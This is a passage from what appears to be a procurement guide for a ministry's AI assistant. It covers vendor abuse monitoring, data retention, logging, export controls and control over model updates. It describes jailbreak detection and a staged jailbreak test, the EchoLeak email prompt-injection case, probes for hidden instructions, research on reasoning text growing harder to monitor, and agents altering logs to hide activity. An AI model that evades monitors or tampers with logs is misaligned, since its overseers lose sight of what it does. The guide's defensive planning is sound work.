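| Model vendor, if it hosts the model | Requests and answers from many customers | Who the clerk is and whether the request is part of the job |
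| Cloud operator | Accounts, keys, machines, network traffic and load; also content, if it runs the model service | The purpose of a request |
| Chip owner | Who rents the machines and how heavily they run | Nearly all content |

The application's operator is best placed to judge whether a request makes sense. A clerk who handles appeals has a reason to open the files of people who have appealed, and no obvious reason to open anyone else's. A model vendor can't make that judgement, but it can recognise an attack on the ministry that it saw used against a bank the week before.

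How well a vendor can tell agencies apart depends partly on how the buyer sets up its accounts. Microsoft monitors for abuse at the level of a resource, which is a customer's own instance of the service. If all 40 agencies share one resource, they look like one customer, and one reckless user's activity counts against all of them. Separate subscriptions would make it easier to confine a suspension to one agency but would require more administration.

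Microsoft also offers customers a separate tool for finding individual abusers. It requires the application to send a user identifier with each request. Microsoft asks customers not to put sensitive personal data in that field, so the ministry would use random codes and keep the list that matches them to clerks. The tool then reports the number of potentially abusive users over time and lists them. If a contractor builds the application without filling in the identifier, the ministry will not get this report, and the omission may go unnoticed because the assistant works without it.

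### Microsoft's monitoring of OpenAI models, step by step

Suppose somebody at the transport agency spends an afternoon trying to get the assistant to ignore its standing instructions. The assistant uses an OpenAI model, which the ministry buys through Microsoft Foundry.

Classifiers first check each request and answer for categories of harm and assign a severity level. Microsoft's algorithms then score the pattern of results based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is rising and whether the behaviour looks deliberate. Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of deliberate behaviour, so the activity that afternoon at the transport agency should score fairly high.

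Microsoft may then take a sample of the suspicious exchanges for review. By default, another AI model reviews them, and the monitoring system doesn't store the text that model processes. If the automated review is too uncertain or unavailable, Microsoft employees may read the text. Microsoft keeps a separate store of exchanges for this human review, in the same geography as the customer's resource. Employees need a manager's approval and a secured workstation, and Microsoft retrieves each exchange by its request number. For resources in the European Economic Area, these employees are also located there. A ministry elsewhere should ask where the employees who might read its exchanges would be located.

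If the review confirms abuse above a threshold, Microsoft tells the customer by email. The customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer doesn't act, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

The ministry therefore learns of the process at its last step, through an email that may go to a contractor who opened the subscription. It gets no running score or list of near misses. The system also checks for breaches of Microsoft's rules. Its classifiers might not flag four thousand requests for addresses, because the requests contain no violent or hateful text.

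The pensions agency could face the opposite error, a false alarm. It handles letters that mention suicide as part of its legitimate work, but a classifier could flag a steady flow of them as a pattern of harmful content. A human reviewer would probably see the difference, but the ministry may not want a Microsoft employee to read pensioners' letters at all. This concern is the usual reason for applying to modify the monitoring.

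After approval, Microsoft stops human review and no longer stores exchanges for it. Automated checks may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may become less accurate. If these checks suggest severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access, or ask the customer to turn human review back on to avoid future limits. Some advanced models have stricter conditions for approval.

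An auditor can check, without asking Microsoft, whether storage for abuse monitoring is off. In the Azure portal, the resource's overview page has a "JSON view", which shows the settings as text. If storage is off, the list of capabilities contains an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". If storage is on, the entry doesn't appear.

### Does the model's maker see anything?

Microsoft hosts the OpenAI models on Foundry itself, and OpenAI can't see the requests or answers. This keeps the ministry's text within one company, but it also means that OpenAI can't find a pattern in that traffic or warn the ministry about one.

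Microsoft announced in June 2026 that Anthropic operates the inference for its Claude models on Microsoft Foundry and is the data processor, even though the computing takes place in Azure. *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (InfoQ, 2026) notes that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic's trust and safety staff, so some of it may leave Azure. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume. The ministry would use one login and get one bill for both companies' models, so a buyer who had checked the OpenAI arrangement could easily assume that it covered Claude.

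Within a few months, Amazon changed who can see customers' requests on Bedrock, its equivalent platform. Before June 2026, the makers of models on Bedrock never saw these requests. InfoQ (2026) reported that this changed with Fable 5, which customers could use only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for possible human review. The setting that gave this permission still exists, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon now does the review that Anthropic requires, and the content doesn't go to Anthropic.

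Amazon's monitoring also differs by model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that the company keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for a time and runs automated checks on it, and that its staff may read what a classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic. A ministry that objects to human review can forbid it with one policy across all its AWS accounts. Requests to Fable then fail with an error, because the ministry's agencies can't use Fable without allowing human review.

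In a third arrangement, Google Cloud logs all traffic to a group of models it calls "Advanced AI", which includes Fable, and both Google and the models' makers run automated tools on the logs. Customers who want to use Fable 5 there have to share the data with Anthropic.

| Model and cloud | Who looks for abuse | Does the maker receive requests and answers? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | No |
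| Claude on Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Yes |
| OpenAI closed models on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No; it did in June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | Google and Anthropic | Yes |

A bidder's general statement about "the model provider" is therefore of little use. The ministry should ask who monitors a specific model on a specific cloud, and require notice before that changes. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the company's monitoring policies apply to these models on every platform that offers them, but the Amazon case shows that the company doing the monitoring can change while the model stays the same.

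Anthropic has begun to offer an arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that suits a ministry better in some respects. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The flags go directly to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

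The ministry would then hear about suspicious patterns before they became grounds for suspension. But Anthropic still decides what the systems look for, and they don't look for wrong appeal deadlines. The ministry also needs staff who can tell real flags from false ones. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026 for eligible customers, so a foreign ministry needs written confirmation that it qualifies before relying on the scheme in a procurement.

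### When the vendor can no longer see

When an on-site package is connected, the vendor's control plane still manages the machines, so the vendor can probably tell which are running and which have failed. The product's settings determine whether it also receives any text. Once the ministry disconnects the package, the vendor receives neither machine status nor text, so it can't see a rise in refusals, an account that is active all night, or a server that keeps restarting unless someone at the ministry reports it.

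The ministry or its local partner has to take over this work, and a round-the-clock desk is expensive. A week has 168 hours, so one seat needs about five people once holidays and illness are included. It is cheaper to review alarms in office hours and automatically limit what each account can do. If the application stops each account after 100 address lookups in a night, a thief with one password gets 100 addresses instead of 4,000, and the security officer can deal with it in the morning. A thief with 40 passwords could still get 4,000, so someone has to compare activity across accounts every week or so.

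Faults need their own measurements because they involve no attacker whose behaviour would trigger an alarm. For each agency and language, the ministry's staff could track the share of requests the system refuses, the number of failed tool calls and the number of drafts that clerks discard. A sudden change in these figures at one agency usually means that somebody has altered something there.

The vendor's view of other customers is harder to replace. When a vendor that hosts the system finds a new jailbreak at one customer, it can search for the same wording at all the others the same day. A disconnected ministry learns of the jailbreak only if the vendor sends a bulletin, and the vendor learns of an attack on the ministry only if the ministry reports it. The contract should name who sends and receives these messages on each side and say how they exchange them without a network connection.

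Disconnection is probably worth all this for a secret-intelligence service. It may not be for a pensions agency with two security staff, because it would protect the letters from the vendor but leave them more exposed to a dishonest clerk.

### Reasoning text and internal states

The operator of an assembled system can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. They also compute activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the model as it processes text. Whoever runs the inference server can record both the reasoning and the activations. Hosted vendors usually withhold the activations and show customers a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

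Suppose the assistant wrongly tells a pensioner that the time for an appeal has run out. A customer of a hosted service sees only the wrong date. The operator of an assembled system may find in the reasoning text that the model counted from the date on the pensioner's letter instead of the date of the decision. The operator could then correct the mistake and search for other letters with the same error.

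Activations are harder to use. An engineer records them while the model reads ordinary letters and letters with hidden instructions, then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart from the activations alone. The probe then runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when it detects hidden instructions. A typical government contractor probably doesn't have the skills to do this, and each new model version needs a new probe, or at least a new test of the old one.

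Reasoning text is easier to read but isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research on two abilities that make such text less useful to a monitor: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Better initial training and some changes in model design improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. The measures of both abilities are imperfect, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. UK AISI reported a similar, wider trend in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its pre-release tests of models show that several properties monitors depend on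 are weakening.

The ministry shouldn't choose an assembled system mainly for access to the model's reasoning, because the record of the model's actions is better evidence. If the assistant opened a file or sent a reply, the database or the mail server has an entry for it, whatever the model wrote beforehand.

The operator should also monitor the server's network connections. Microsoft scans the software containers of the models it sells directly for weaknesses that could leak data, but it doesn't scan every model in its catalogue. A ministry that downloads a model and its serving software from a public site may get no such check. An inference server has little reason to contact an unknown address abroad, so the ministry can block these connections and treat each attempt as a warning sign.

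The operator of an assembled system, like the disconnected ministry, sees only its own traffic. Open weights make this worse because an attacker can download the same model, practise on it privately for as long as necessary, and use the finished attack on the ministry only once. Practice against a hosted model leaves traces in the vendor's records. Ministries that run the same open-weight model could partly compensate by sharing their alerts, perhaps through a national cybersecurity agency.

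### Monitoring the chips

Chips and data centres get the most diplomatic attention of any layer, although their operators see the least content. On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The deal requires security for physical and remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, in which a data centre has to establish who is renting its machines. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

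Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) describes the centres for the 200,000 chips as American-owned rather than American-operated. The owner is often also the operator, but the operator matters more for monitoring because its staff keep the customer records and control the accounts.

Under an official opinion from 2009, US export controls did not cover the rental of computing power, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that couldn't import certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country. A new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence when chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,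 such as China. The bureau also requires data centres to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were the standard for AI work in 2023. The threshold can apply to several linked data centres together, and also covers a centre that starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. An assistant that handles three requests a second needs far less computing power than this.

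These checks protect the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States, as the bureau says openly. They may also help the buyer a little, since guards and access controls keep intruders away from everyone's machines. But if the ministry rented space in one of these centres, the operator's identity check would only confirm that it was a real ministry. The check wouldn't reveal that somebody was copying the pension register. It also wouldn't detect a thief using the ministry's stolen cloud credentials, because the name on the account would still be correct.

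The announcement of the Qatar deal gives no Qatari regulator a role in the checks or access to their results. Qatar's authorities could presumably demand records from QAI under their own law. For the 200,000 chips in American-run centres, they would do better to make access to the records a condition of the centres' operating permits.

A government has a practical reason to want them. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule, and it may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. A country could therefore face these measures because of activity in a data centre whose customer list its own regulator had never seen.

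### Staging a harmless abuse

A ministry can find out who monitors its system by staging harmless misuse. The test needs several dozen test accounts and 4,000 invented pensioners in a separate copy of the register. One manager at the vendor should approve the test in writing, since it could otherwise lead to a real suspension, but the monitoring staff shouldn't know the date. Any part designed to attract the vendor's attention should run on a separate subscription from the one agencies use for their daily work.

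One test account first requests all 4,000 addresses between midnight and five in the morning, about 13 a minute. Some weeks later, 40 accounts collect the same addresses over 20 working days. Another account spends an afternoon trying to make the assistant abandon its standing instructions and provide a harmless soup recipe. To simulate a malfunction, the ministry changes a rule at one small agency, with the agency head's consent, so that the assistant refuses a common type of letter. Clerks can answer those letters by hand for a few days.

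For each pattern, an observer writes down who noticed, when, what gave it away, and whom they told. The results for a hosted package might look like this, with all the entries invented:

| Staged pattern | Who noticed | When | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 addresses, one account, one night | The ministry's gateway alarm | After 40 minutes | A shared mailbox, which an officer read at 8.15 |
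| 4,000 addresses, 40 accounts, 20 days | Nobody | Never | Nobody |
| An afternoon of jailbreak attempts | The vendor | The next day | The contractor, who told the ministry six days later |
| Refusals of one type of letter | Clerks | The first morning | The help desk, which closed each complaint separately |

In three of the four cases, someone noticed the problem, but the news reached the wrong office and went no further. This is cheap to fix. AWS, for example, sends questions about suspected abuse to the email address on the customer's account and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply, so the ministry should give AWS an address that staff monitor before it buys any new monitoring software.

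The second row needs more work, because the ministry would have to compare accounts with each other and then repeat the 20-day test to see whether the comparison finds them. If the vendor reported nothing, the ministry should also ask to see what the vendor recorded, since an analyst may have noticed the pattern, recognised it as harmless and had no instruction to report it.

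## Logs: what is recorded, who keeps it and who can obtain it

A vendor's record of suspicious activity helps the ministry only if the record still exists and the ministry can get it. Complaints often arrive late. Suppose the pensioner complains in March that January's letter gave the wrong deadline for an appeal. The ministry then has to work out what happened from whatever records still exist.

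The vendor may have installed a new model version that week, and it may be worse at counting days. The application may have fetched last year's regulation. Or the assistant may have miscounted even with a good model version and the right regulation. The letter would look the same in each case, and so would a log that contained only the clerk's request and the assistant's answer.

### The records an investigator needs

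Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, study systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as databases and email. They trace failures to the system itself, to the context it worked in, or to errors in how it handled the task. The new model version would be a system factor, the old regulation a contextual one, and the miscount an error. For each group they list the records that could confirm or rule out a cause. Applied to the ministry, their approach leads to a list like this:

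| Record | Layer that produces it | What it could settle about the January letter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Application and gateway | What the clerk asked for and what the assistant wrote |
| Retrieved documents, with versions | Application, or the vendor's search feature | Which year's regulation the assistant used |
| Tool calls, with their results | Application, and the database or mail server it called | Which files the assistant opened and whether it sent the letter |
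| Model and filter versions, with settings | Inference server and filter | Whether something changed shortly before the error |
| Standing instructions | Application | Whether they gave a wrong rule for counting days |
| Administrative actions | Cloud control plane and gateway | Who made the change |
| Server and chip events | Inference server and machines | Whether a fault cut the pensioner's letter short |

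Without these records, outsiders may be unable to tell why an AI system failed. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the history of Microsoft's defences. A ministry that received a letter with hidden instructions would need the same information.

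*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list separates what the agent was allowed to do from what it did. If the ministry requires a clerk to approve each reply before the assistant sends it, the log should contain that rule and the name of the clerk who approved each letter. It should also record whose permissions the assistant used. If the assistant opens every file through one shared account, the pension register's own log will contain thousands of entries a day for "assistant" and no clerk's name.

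The register's log is still worth having. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that both the organisation running an agent and the organisation providing a tool could keep logs. The first log may be more useful for understanding how the tool affects the agent's behaviour, and the second for understanding the effects of the tool itself. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide its activity, and comparing the two logs helps detect this. The assistant should therefore have no permission to change either log.

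The experts also want a record of the authentication tokens the agent used, the digital passes that let it into other systems. Anyone who reads a working token in a log can use it, so the ministry should record a reference number for each token instead, which is enough to trace it. Both lists rest largely on expert judgement, and Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary, so the ministry should expect to add to the table above after its first real investigation.

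### What each arrangement records

| | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually recorded from the start | Administrative actions on the ministry's account; conversations, in some features; the vendor's safety copy, for some models | Administrative actions and machine faults | Times, lengths and errors of requests |
| Somebody must switch on or build | A full copy of the text for the ministry; user codes; filter results | Full text, retrieved documents and filter results | Nearly everything else, including versions and tool calls |
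| The ministry normally can't obtain | Full reasoning text, internal filter scores, the vendor's server and chip events, training records | Training records; anything the vendor's software never writes down | Training records, unless the developer publishes them |

For the models it hosts itself on Foundry, Microsoft offers a programming interface that stores conversation history automatically and a separate feature, stored completions, that saves pairs of requests and answers. The data stays in the customer's part of Azure, and the customer can delete it at any time. This helps protect privacy, but a contractor whose account has deletion rights could also delete evidence of its own mistake. The ministry should copy these records to storage where the contractor cannot delete them.

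On Amazon Bedrock, an application can add "store=false" to a request to ask that the text not be stored. AWS warns that some models may still keep the text for safety review. If that happened to the pensioner's letter, the vendor would have a copy that the ministry couldn't retrieve.

Even when an administrative log records a change, an alarm can miss it. Amazon's CloudTrail records changes to a customer's settings, and security teams set alarms based on those records. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) found that changes to data retention made through Bedrock's newer interface appeared under a different source name from ordinary Bedrock activity. An alarm set for only the usual name would have missed someone turning retention on. An auditor can check for this by changing the setting in a test account and seeing whether the alarm goes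 off.

With an on-site package, the ministry has the disks but depends on the vendor's software to write useful records on them. In an assembled system, the contractor can record almost anything, including the model's reasoning, but has to set this up before staff start using the system, because text that the server never saved can't be recovered.

### Customers who want the vendor to keep nothing

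Many large customers ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor doesn't store requests or answers. Customers have told Anthropic that they want this because letting another vendor hold data may require them to notify their clients and rewrite contracts, and because in some regulated work only certain people may read the material. Pension letters are a similar case, since they often describe illness and debt.

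In June 2026 Anthropic made 30 days' storage of prompts and answers a condition of using Fable 5, even for organisations that had zero retention for older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get through. When read alone, a single variation can look like a clerk's clumsy wording. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the policy "carries real costs for us with customers" but lets it research jailbreaks and reduce the damage they do. Engineers can't easily fix a jailbreak if the prompt that worked has been deleted.

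A German practitioner quoted by InfoQ called the data retention rule a deal breaker and expected many European companies to agree. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, citing Reuters, reported that Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained text. Approved reviewers can open it in cases such as a flag from the automated systems, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An ordinary letter from 14 January would be gone by mid-February, a month before the pensioner complained. Anthropic might keep a flagged letter for longer than the ministry's own deletion schedule allows.

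The rule also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic lets some eligible customers use all three models with zero retention for internal business applications until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its scheme for monitoring data held in the customer's own cloud account, is ready for them. Anthropic can withdraw the exemption earlier. On Amazon's platforms, the exemption for Fable 5 and 5.1 was due to end on 31 December 2026, according to the copy of Amazon's announcement in HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*. A ministry that signs a contract in 2027 shouldn't rely on the exemption. Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the cloud company will bill for storage. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, The Stack reported.

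Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under zero retention, which is true if the vendor holds the only copy of the logs. A ministry can ask the vendor to keep nothing and still keep its own complete copy of what it sends and receives. It would lose the records that never leave the vendor's service, and the vendor would be less able to spot attacks. A pensions agency may find this acceptable.

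### Buying the same model through another cloud

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to Fable 5 wherever a customer bought it, but the company that kept the data varied. On Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic kept the data at first, and Amazon's launch announcement warned that it would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". The setting that allowed this was not available in Amazon's web console, so someone had to change it with a command. InfoQ reported that security teams had no advance notice of it.

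AWS now keeps the copy itself for up to 30 days, but the customer still has to opt in separately for each of Amazon's geographic regions. Older models are unaffected. For example, AWS keeps nothing from Claude Opus 4.8, even in an account that allows retention for Fable.

The logs have a gap when Fable's filter blocks a request and Opus 4.8 answers it. AWS said in June that the answer follows Opus 4.8's retention rules, so AWS kept no copy of it. An investigator might therefore find the blocked request in Amazon's safety store but not the answer the clerk received.

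The arrangement on Google Cloud is less clear. Google Cloud keeps its log of Fable traffic for up to 30 days in the region the customer chose. It requires customers to share this data with Anthropic, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the data inside Google's cloud, or one of them may be out of date. The ministry should get a written answer on which is the case.

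On Microsoft Foundry, where Anthropic runs the service, the customer sets retention for each Azure subscription. An organisation with zero retention needs a separate subscription for Fable. The ministry could use this separation to give its programmers Fable on one subscription and send pension letters to an older model on another.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed logging rules than any other law a buyer is likely to face. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes some systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An assistant that assesses whether a pensioner qualifies for a benefit would probably be high-risk, while one that only summarises letters might not be.

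Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. SpringLex's *Article 12 Record-keeping* lists three purposes the records must serve: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation. Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires providers to keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the appliedAI Institute.

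A vendor's safety copy that is kept for 30 days can't meet a six-month retention requirement. Under the Act, a body that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name can be the provider. A ministry with an assembled system may therefore have the provider's duties as well as its own, and it can't assume that the provider's duties fall on the model's maker.

The Act leaves the content of the logs fairly open. Pustozerova and colleagues note that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or the transfer of tasks between agents. They also warn that the six-month retention period required for logs may end before anyone recognises a gradual attack. A ministry could therefore comply with the law and still lack the records to explain the January letter.

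These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
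| High-risk systems built into products under EU safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities, already in use before the rules apply | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The 2030 date comes from Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The duties apply sooner if an older system's design changes significantly. If the ministry bought its assistant in early 2027 and redesigned it in 2028, it could lose two years of the grace period. Even without a redesign, the ministry would do better to build the log at the start, because adding one later means changing the application at 40 agencies.

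European data-protection law, by contrast, requires organisations to limit the personal data they hold and how long they keep it. The ministry therefore needs a reason for keeping each kind of record and a date for deleting it. The European Commission has proposed changes to this law too, but these were still under negotiation when the AI amendment entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

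### When the log is under another country's law

A foreign court may be able to order the release of a log even if it is stored in a domestic data centre. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is abroad. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, raised this concern about the text Anthropic retained from European customers.

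Since the legal test is control, the ministry should ask who can open the log as well as where it is stored. A vendor that holds only encrypted text and cannot use the key cannot hand over anything readable. This protection isn't always available; Google Cloud, for example, doesn't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with the customer's own keys. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards allows customer-managed keys, but the storage Anthropic names is at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A ministry outside the United States should therefore find out whether the cloud company could use the keys under a court order.

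If a customer lets AWS spread requests over several regions, AWS stores the retained text in whichever region processed the request. If the ministry chose a region for legal reasons, it could lose that legal benefit by using a setting meant to improve speed.

The ministry may struggle to obtain a record that a vendor holds abroad. Its auditors have no direct power over staff in another country, and a formal request between governments commonly takes months. By then, the vendor would have deleted a copy kept for only 30 days. The ministry therefore needs a contractual right to order the vendor to preserve a named record immediately, even if who may see it is still in dispute.

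### How much the ministry has to store

If an average exchange takes up 8 kilobytes, or about 1,300 words of English, 2 million exchanges a month take up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

Records of agents are much bigger because each time the assistant uses a tool, the application usually sends the model all the earlier text again along with the result. Ten calls of 20 kilobytes each make a record of 200 kilobytes. Two million such records a month take up 400 gigabytes, or 2.4 terabytes over six months, which a single hard disk can hold. The ministry would want a second copy in another building.

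The figure could be higher for Thai or Hindi text, because common text encoding uses three bytes for a character in those languages and one for an English letter. Attaching a 1-megabyte scan to every exchange would add 2 terabytes a month, so the log should contain the scan's reference number and digital fingerprint, and the scan itself should stay in the case file.

The risk of theft is a better reason to limit the log than the cost of storage, which is low. After six months the log would contain 12 million exchanges, many of them about people's health and money, and would be a tempting target for thieves. The ministry could replace names with codes, require two officials to approve any search of the full text, and record every search. It could also keep model versions, filter rules and standing instructions for years, since they contain almost no personal data, and delete the letters once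 the time for complaints has passed.

### Keeping a copy at the gateway

The gateway is the easiest place for the ministry to make its own copy, because it works the same way with any vendor. It numbers each request and saves it with the time, the agency and the clerk's code before forwarding it, so a crash halfway through still leaves a record. When the answer comes back, the gateway saves it with the model version, any notice that a filter acted, and the vendor's own request number, which the vendor will probably need to find its record of the exchange.

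The gateway should also pass its number for each request to the application and the databases. Clocks on different machines drift apart, so without a shared number an investigator may have to guess which file openings belonged to which letter. To make tampering visible, each record can include the fingerprint of the one before it, so that deleting a record leaves a mismatch. If the gateway sends the latest fingerprint to the audit office every evening, even the gateway's administrator can't change the records up to that point without being detected.

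The gateway records only what passes through it, so it can miss much of what happens inside the vendor's service. One Microsoft feature for connecting a customer's documents fetches relevant passages after the request reaches the service and adds them to the text the model reads. The gateway would record the user's question but not those passages. When the service stores conversations, the application may send only "make it shorter" and a reference to an earlier exchange, so the record of that request would not include the text being shortened. The gateway also doesn't record tool calls made inside the service, instructions the vendor adds, or the vendor's reasons for blocking something.

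The ministry can avoid some of these gaps by having its own application fetch the documents and send the whole conversation with each request. This makes requests longer and gives the contractor more to build. For the remaining gaps, the ministry has to ask the vendor to return the missing information with each answer, and accept that some of it will stay with the vendor.

### Rebuilding one letter

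A retrieval drill tests whether these arrangements work. An auditor picks a letter that the pensions agency sent about ten weeks ago, without telling the contractor in advance. Starting from the letter rather than the log is important because a letter with no log entry shows that an agency has been bypassing the gateway.

The auditor then asks for each of the seven kinds of record and writes down who supplied it, how long it took and whose permission it needed. The model version is likely to be a common gap. Many applications call a model by a general name that always points to the newest release. If the log contains only that name, nobody at the ministry can tell which version wrote the letter.

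If the records are complete, the auditor can try to reproduce the answer. According to Ezell and colleagues, this requires the same model version, the same settings and the complete input, among other things. In an assembled system, the contractor can load the old model file if somebody kept it. On a hosted service, the ministry depends on the vendor still offering that version.

One run isn't enough, since most models' answers vary somewhat at random. Even if the auditor runs the request 20 times, an error that occurs in one answer out of ten has about a 12 percent chance of never appearing. If the wrong deadline does appear, the auditor changes one thing at a time, starting with the regulation. If the error disappears when the current regulation replaces the old one, the old document was probably the cause, and the ministry can search its log for every other letter that relied on it.

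## Who can change the system or switch it off

If the retrieval drill finds that a new model version went live two days before the assistant wrote the January letter, the ministry will want to know who installed it, whether anyone at the ministry agreed to it, and whether the old version is still available. The term vendors tend to use for this, "managing updates", covers at least seven separate powers, and several parties may hold them.

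### Seven powers and their holders

| Power | Hosted package | On-site package | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the model | Vendor or its model supplier | Ministry staff, with files from the vendor | Contractor |
| Change a filter | Vendor; ministry within its settings | Ministry staff within the settings; vendor beyond them | Contractor |
| Change standing instructions | Ministry for its own; vendor for any it adds | Ministry staff | Contractor |
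| Retire a version | Model developer | Vendor can end support, but the copy stays | Ministry |
| Revoke a licence or account | Vendor or cloud company | Vendor for the licence; ministry for accounts | Ministry for users' accounts; data-centre company for the machines |
| Update chip firmware | Cloud operator, with the chip maker's files | Ministry or local partner, with the chip maker's files | Data-centre company, with the chip maker's files |
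| Suspend the service | Vendor or cloud company | Ministry; vendor too, if connected | Ministry, contractor or data-centre company |

Any party in the last row can stop the assistant on its own. In a hosted package, the ministry could lose the model because of a dispute involving the model's maker, even if the ministry is on good terms with the cloud company.

The ministry can also stop its own use of the assistant by blocking requests at the gateway. This works in all three arrangements, except for any agency whose application bypasses the gateway.

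The ministry also needs to know whether it will hear about a change, whether it can refuse, and whether it can go back. For a hosted package, the usual answers are these, though a contract can improve on them:

| Change | Is the ministry told? | Can it refuse? | Can it go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | Usually | Until the old version retires | Until the old version retires |
| New filter or threshold | Sometimes, often afterwards | No | No |
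| Vendor's own instructions | Often not | No | No |
| Retirement of a version | Yes, weeks or months ahead | No | No |
| Revoked account | Yes, sometimes afterwards | It can appeal | If the vendor agrees |
| Chip firmware | Rarely | No | No |
| Suspension | Sometimes only when it happens | No | When whoever ordered it relents |

A disconnected on-site package changes only when somebody at the site installs an update. The ministry can therefore refuse almost any update, and it can return to an earlier version if it kept the old files. Firmware may be an exception, because some hardware won't load an older version once a newer one is in place. This stops attackers from reinstalling firmware with known holes, but it also stops the ministry from undoing a bad update. In a connected package, the vendor may be able to make changes through its control plane, so an auditor should ask which updates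 install automatically.

The contractor for an assembled system can make most of these changes without telling anyone. The ministry can prevent unannounced model changes by having the inference server load only files whose digital fingerprints a ministry official has approved. This check works only if the contractor cannot edit the list of approved fingerprints.

### Pinning a version

With version pinning, an application requests one version by its full name instead of a general name that always points to the newest release. The ministry can then test a new version on its own letters, move one small agency to it, and move the other 39 when the results are good enough.

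Pinning also limits the ministry's exposure to problems with new products. In its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the June suspension might especially affect companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model. Such a company could have switched to Fable 5 without anyone deciding to, then lost access three days after launch. If it had pinned an older Claude model, the suspension would not have affected it.

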